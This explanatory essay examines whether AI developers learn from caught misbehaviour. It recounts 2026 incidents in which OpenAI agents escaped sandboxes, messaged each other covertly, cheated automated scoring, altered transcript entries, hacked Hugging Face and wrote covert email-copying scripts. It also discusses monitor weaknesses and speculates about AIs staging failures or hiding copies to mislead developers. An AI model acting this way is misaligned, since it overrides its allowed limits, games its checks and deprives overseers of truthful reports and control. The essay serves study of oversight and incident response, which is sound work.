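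All four models then received the same post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But the effect may not last. The online summary of the work, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that harmless further training moved models back towards their earlier rates, so those trained on negative accounts of AI got worse again.

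These models were small by 2026 standards, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than carrying out a task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the idea on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

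On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In conversational tests, the two that had read about AI mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI's researchers had no good explanation for why documents about misaligned AIs sometimes led to better behaviour than documents about well-behaved ones. They suggest that reading either kind of document may make the problem more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training.

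Anthropic got better results with different text. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the company's written principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behaved admirably. With a large, well-constructed set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI used only one collection of fictional scenarios and says it may have used too little text, so the two results don't contradict each other.

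The experiments show that text about AI can change how a model behaves, but they give little reason to keep incidents secret. Documents about misaligned AIs did little lasting damage in most of the tests, and adding good examples seems to do more than removing bad ones. None of the experiments tested what a model learns from reading that another AI misbehaved and its developers caught it. To find out, researchers could give two models the same stories of misbehaviour, except that the AI gets caught in one set and gets away with it in the other.

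### Where the comparison with human plotters fails

Most of the difficulties defenders face after a human attack are smaller for AI developers. An explosion destroys evidence, but a developer can keep a transcript of everything an agent did, as if the police had a recording of a plotter's every action and many of his thoughts. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, such a log contains the original instructions, the model's comments and reasoning, each use of a software tool and what the tool returned.

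Records of what an AI did are not always complete or reliable. Wijk and colleagues had records of more than 90% of the relevant activity from the Hugging Face break-in, but the agents had altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious test alterations but could not rule out subtler ones.

Developers can also repeat an incident with one detail changed, whereas nobody can rerun the Munich putsch trial with a different judge. Kutasov and colleagues could change the AI's name in a story and measure the effect on the rate of sabotage. With 1,000 independent runs of each version, chance would almost never produce a difference as large as 22% versus 15%. Terrorism researchers, by contrast, struggle to find a few hundred comparable groups in half a century of attacks.

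METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems, wants independent investigators to use these advantages. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), they would need enough access to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar incidents. Retraining the model without parts of that data and testing it again would help show which parts caused the behaviour. This could resolve much of the uncertainty about causes that attackers and defenders both face after a bomb fails. However, retraining a large model is expensive, and a model that recognizes the test may not repeat the behaviour.

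A developer chooses what its model trains on, whereas no government has that control over what a militant reads from childhood. The developer can add good examples, remove a description of a test or change which behaviour earns a reward. This control is far from perfect, as the unexplained results at OpenAI show, but it means that the defender chooses much of what the attacker learns from.

Finally, one correction can reach every copy of a model. When a developer replaces the weights on its own servers, every run that starts afterwards uses the new ones, whereas the people a bomb-maker has taught keep their skills after the police arrest him. The advantage is smaller if the developer has published the weights, because people who downloaded them can keep running the old version.

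## Do AI developers learn from attempts that are caught?

Transcripts, repeatable experiments and control over training help developers only if someone studies the evidence and acts on it. Whether people will do so is the central question in a debate about warning shots, which are failed or limited harmful acts by AI systems that could alert people to a larger danger. Optimists expect many warning shots before any AI can cause a catastrophe, and expect people to react, while pessimists expect few clear ones and poor reactions. For years they had very few cases to argue about, but in 2026 there were dozens, many of them at OpenAI.

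### Would the most overconfident AI attack first?

The optimists' main argument is that if many AIs are plotting to seize power, the first to attack will probably fail, and people will then know that such AIs exist. Each AI has to guess how long it needs to prepare, which is very hard, and the one with the most overconfident guess will attack first.

Optimists illustrate this with a small simulation. Suppose 1,000 AIs are secretly plotting and each needs 10 years. Their estimates of this time are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two thirds fall between 8 and 12 years. Each AI attacks when its estimated time is up, so the lowest estimate determines when the first attack comes. The table gives the median time of the first attack for different numbers of plotters.

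| Number of plotters | First attack | Time left before well-prepared attacks begin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | Year 3.6 | 6.4 years |
| 10 | Year 7.0 | 3.0 years |
| 3 | Year 8.4 | 1.6 years |
| 1 | Year 10.0 | None |

In this simulation, the other 999 AIs don't revise their plans after the first one fails, and the defenders don't improve their defences. If people did nothing, about 500 of the AIs would attack too early and the rest would start succeeding from year 10. The simulation therefore shows how long people might have to react, but not whether they would.

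It also assumes that the AIs guess independently. Copies of one model would probably make similar mistakes, so a thousand copies may act more like one plotter than like a thousand independent ones. Rapid progress could also reverse the result. If early AIs correctly think they need many decades while later ones need only a year, a later AI may be ready before an early, overconfident one attacks.

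A weak first attack might also make people complacent. The optimists reply that this could happen after one weak attack but is unlikely after a series of increasingly strong ones. They may be right, but the research on near misses found that people who escape harm by luck often conclude they are safe.

### Warnings that teach the wrong lesson

*Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 essay accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI developers are not in a position to learn much from failure. In January 1967 a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line and worked out what had made the fire worse. It later sent seven missions to land on the moon, and six succeeded. According to the essay, NASA could learn from the fire because its engineers understood every component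 and the spacecraft was already close to working. When an AI misbehaves, the essay argues, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

The essay also predicts that people will draw the wrong lessons from a disaster. An AI that causes one and gets caught is probably fairly weak, so companies could deny that the disaster is evidence about stronger AIs. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue for building better AI faster to defend against pandemics. The essay's main precedent is COVID. Researchers still dispute whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic, but the essay argues that the mere possibility was a good reason to ban the most dangerous virus research, which did not happen.

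COVID is a fair example of a wasted warning, but other shocks have led to action. Airport screening followed the Southern Airways hijacking, and the essay itself notes that after September 11 the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. The essay therefore advises having a plan ready before the shock, which is sensible even for readers who don't share its aim of halting the development of the most advanced AI.

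A very capable AI might even choose what developers learn from its failure. It could stage a clumsy attempt at seizing power and stop misbehaving whenever its developers add a particular instruction. They would then rely on that instruction with a more powerful model, where it wouldn't work. Or the AI could hide a copy of itself somewhere else and then provoke a pause that holds up its rivals. Developers have a great advantage over police because they can repeat an incident with one detail changed, but in these cases the results would show only how the AI wanted to appear.

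Such an AI would have to predict its developers' reactions well and be willing to get caught. No evidence from 2026 suggests that any model did this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating. But in its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers rather than automated graders, and the agents wrote openly about the deception in their reasoning.

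### Six weeks of warnings

The Hugging Face break-in succeeded, and OpenAI discovered its own part in it only afterwards. But OpenAI had noticed smaller incidents in the preceding weeks, and its response to those is a better test of whether developers learn from attempts they catch.

The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, closed computing environments with little or no internet access. They could install software through a shared internal service, and they misused it to leave messages for each other and to get online.

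| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8–12 May | One agent, given an impossible task, tries to get online and fails. Four days later another leaves the first message asking other agents for help. | Does not react |
| 26 May | Agents get online through the shared service | An internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service | A monitoring tool raises an alert the next day. Staff trace it to a test of hacking skills and decide that the test can continue. |
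| 4–7 July | The agents' heavy use makes the service crash | Staff discover the takeover, rebuild the service, close the gaps they know about and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents get online again and set up a new message board | Does not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Does not detect it |
| 19–21 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's own systems | An alert leads staff to stop the test. They link the agents to Hugging Face a day later and announce it the day after that. |

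OpenAI had little trouble noticing the attack and finding out who was behind it, the first two conditions for learning. The June alert came within a day, and staff knew that their own agents were responsible, but they did not understand what the attack meant. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize in early July that the messages between agents were important, although another team had seen some of them in May. In RAND's terms, the company acquired the knowledge but did not interpret and distribute it well enough to use it.

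The repairs in early July were a very narrow form of single-loop learning. Staff closed the route that the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's developer, but they did not ask why agents kept looking for routes. The rebuilt service went online early on 6 July, and less than two days later agents were using it to reach the internet.

Hugging Face also caught the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's systems and contained nothing that suggested a connection with Hugging Face. Staff found the connection on 20 July,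 when passwords and keys among the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

The final response was faster, but staff still took about five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the test. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. In Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

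### What training taught the agents

While staff were missing these warnings, OpenAI's training was rewarding the behaviour that caused them. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the automated scoring rewarded the result. OpenAI later searched the agents' written reasoning and found that probing of forbidden systems had increased during a training run that helped produce the main model in the break-in. Improper communication between agents did not become much more common during that run, but serious cases, such as passing each other data, rose sharply.

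The agents that set up the message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. Rebuilding the service did not change what the model had learned from that training. This is probably the clearest case of an AI "attacker" learning more than its developer, and much of what it learned came from the developer's own scoring.

Impossible tasks make this worse, because an honest agent can never score on them. Suppose undetected cheating scores 1, an honest failure scores 0, and the developer catches a fraction c of cheating attempts. If caught cheating scores 0, cheating earns 1 − c on average, so training favours it even when the developer catches 90% of attempts. If caught cheating scores −1, the average is 1 − 2c, and training discourages cheating once the developer catches more than half. Catching an agent therefore teaches it not to cheat only if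 cheating scores worse on average than an honest failure.

The hacking test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Agents given more room to reason were also more likely to join in.

The agents misunderstood their situation too. According to Wijk and colleagues, they worked out within hours how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained an answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never had such a check. The agents did more harm than if they had understood that they could simply cheat, whereas drawing the wrong lesson usually makes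 attackers less dangerous.

OpenAI instead reports that the agents were looking online for solutions to the tasks. The disagreement matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that were targeting the scoring system. In both accounts, impossible tasks played a large part.

This goes well beyond the blind retraining that *Will there be warning shots?* describes. OpenAI identified rewards for the wrong behaviour, a set of tasks that encouraged it and a service that made it possible. OpenAI still can't say what inside the model makes it persist where another model would give up, so it understands the cause less well than NASA did after the fire. But a developer can stop rewarding a behaviour without understanding every number in the model.

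Some of what the agents learned did not depend on training. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Replacing the first model would not have prevented this.

### The pauses of August and September

By August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments, tested them by attacking them and expanded its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer to gather more evidence that its safeguards worked.

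In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September. But OpenAI says it resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, which suggests that the incident happened around 20 September.

The August work had clearly not closed every gap, but OpenAI's next reaction suggests that it had learned something. In June, staff knew that agents were misusing a shared service and let the test continue. In September, the company stopped training its most capable models after a much smaller incident. The lessons of the summer seem to have improved how it responds to incidents more than how it prevents them. Public pressure may explain part of the change. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports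 that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. The company expects to have to pause again as new problems emerge.

OpenAI also made better use of the second pause than of the break in early July. After the July break, it resumed testing a day after its repairs, leaving any remaining flaws for the next batch of agents to find. During the second pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes before it resumed. They succeeded in several ways, some of which gave them access to the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used.

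AI developers can order attacks on their own defences whenever they like, which few other defenders can do. The Navy, for example, had no control over when al-Qaeda attacked at Aden. Developers also keep the lessons to themselves, provided that they do not train later models on the successful escapes or leave the agents' notes where others can find them.

In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says these tests found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our ...". This wording does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or easy to use but hard to hide.

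Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said on 22 October that their pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

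A second team's findings can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company knows of 20 flaws and an outside team finds 10, 5 of which the company already knew. Since the company knew half of what the outsiders found, this suggests that its 20 flaws are about half of the total, which would be about 40. Together the two teams know of 25, so about 15 remain that neither has found. The real number is probably higher, because flaws that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other too. If nearly everything the outsiders find is new to the company, it has good reason to delay training.

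### Do the repairs work?

OpenAI has some evidence that developers learn from attempts that are caught. After the break-in, it built a test of how often a model attacks off-limits systems during the same hacking exercise. When the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler research setup. An automated reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI checked. The company says its new system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

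These results are preliminary, come from the company's own tests, and concern an incident it had already studied in detail. A monitor that detects the last attack may miss the next one, which could look quite different. The agents' behaviour had already changed between May and July.

In June, moreover, the alarm did go off, but people decided that it wasn't serious. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule deals with the problem more directly than a better monitor would. It makes stopping the default, so the engineer on call no longer has to prove that something is dangerous. Its weakness is that frequent false alarms could teach staff to dismiss alerts. If 99 alerts out of 100 are false, staff who dismiss an alert will usually be right, and they will be tempted to dismiss the real one too.

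A fix for one kind of attack may also lead a model to behave in a way that resembles another. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* says this had happened a few weeks earlier. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behavior came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the text that an agent reads.

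Other incidents took much longer to come out. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under the company's new disclosure rules, published in September. Outsiders had forced at least one earlier admission. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) says Reuters revealed that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

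By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It has been searching its old records since July, so the number of known incidents would grow even if the agents' behaviour had not got worse. The date of each incident is more informative than the date of its disclosure. The repairs may be working if most of the incidents turn out to predate August, but not if incidents keep happening at the same rate.

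### Do the lessons reach anyone else?

Lessons about software flaws are the easiest to pass on. During its escape tests in September, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The underlying fault had been fixed in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew attackers could exploit it, but no new version came out at the time. After OpenAI reported the problem, Brotli's developers released updated versions, so everyone who installs them benefits from OpenAI's finding.

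Lessons about how agents behave seem to spread less easily. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Yet only two months after the assessment ended, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for each other, and the company did not realize how much the messages mattered until July.

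In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted them to check their own records, which would mean they learned something useful from a rival. It may also have made it less embarrassing to admit something they already knew. Either way, all three companies' models had broken into real systems before any of the companies learned from another's case.

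METR wants independent investigations of such incidents, and it also wants AI companies to log them systematically. So far, outsiders have studied the agents' conduct in the Hugging Face attack much more closely than OpenAI's own conduct. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, but their review did not cover its investigation process or planned repairs, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that a newer programme goes further and will let Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce examine OpenAI's experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. However, Apollo Research can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material.

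Governments have learned mostly from what companies and outside researchers chose to tell them. In the case closest to a true failed attack, Transluce said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this, but it did warn the federal agencies whose sites its agents had used. That same week, President Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI. He also said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". So the federal government had the information but saw little reason to change its policy, and having a reason to change is the last of the four conditions for learning.

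Some American states reacted more strongly. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California sued it on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), California alleges at least 80 incidents and claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and obstructed the state's inquiries. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has.

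A lawsuit can make ignoring the next alert more expensive and reveal documents that a company would rather keep private. But it can also make companies more reluctant to look for incidents or admit them. When writing their report, Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that harsh findings might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. California says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times, so other developers may conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.
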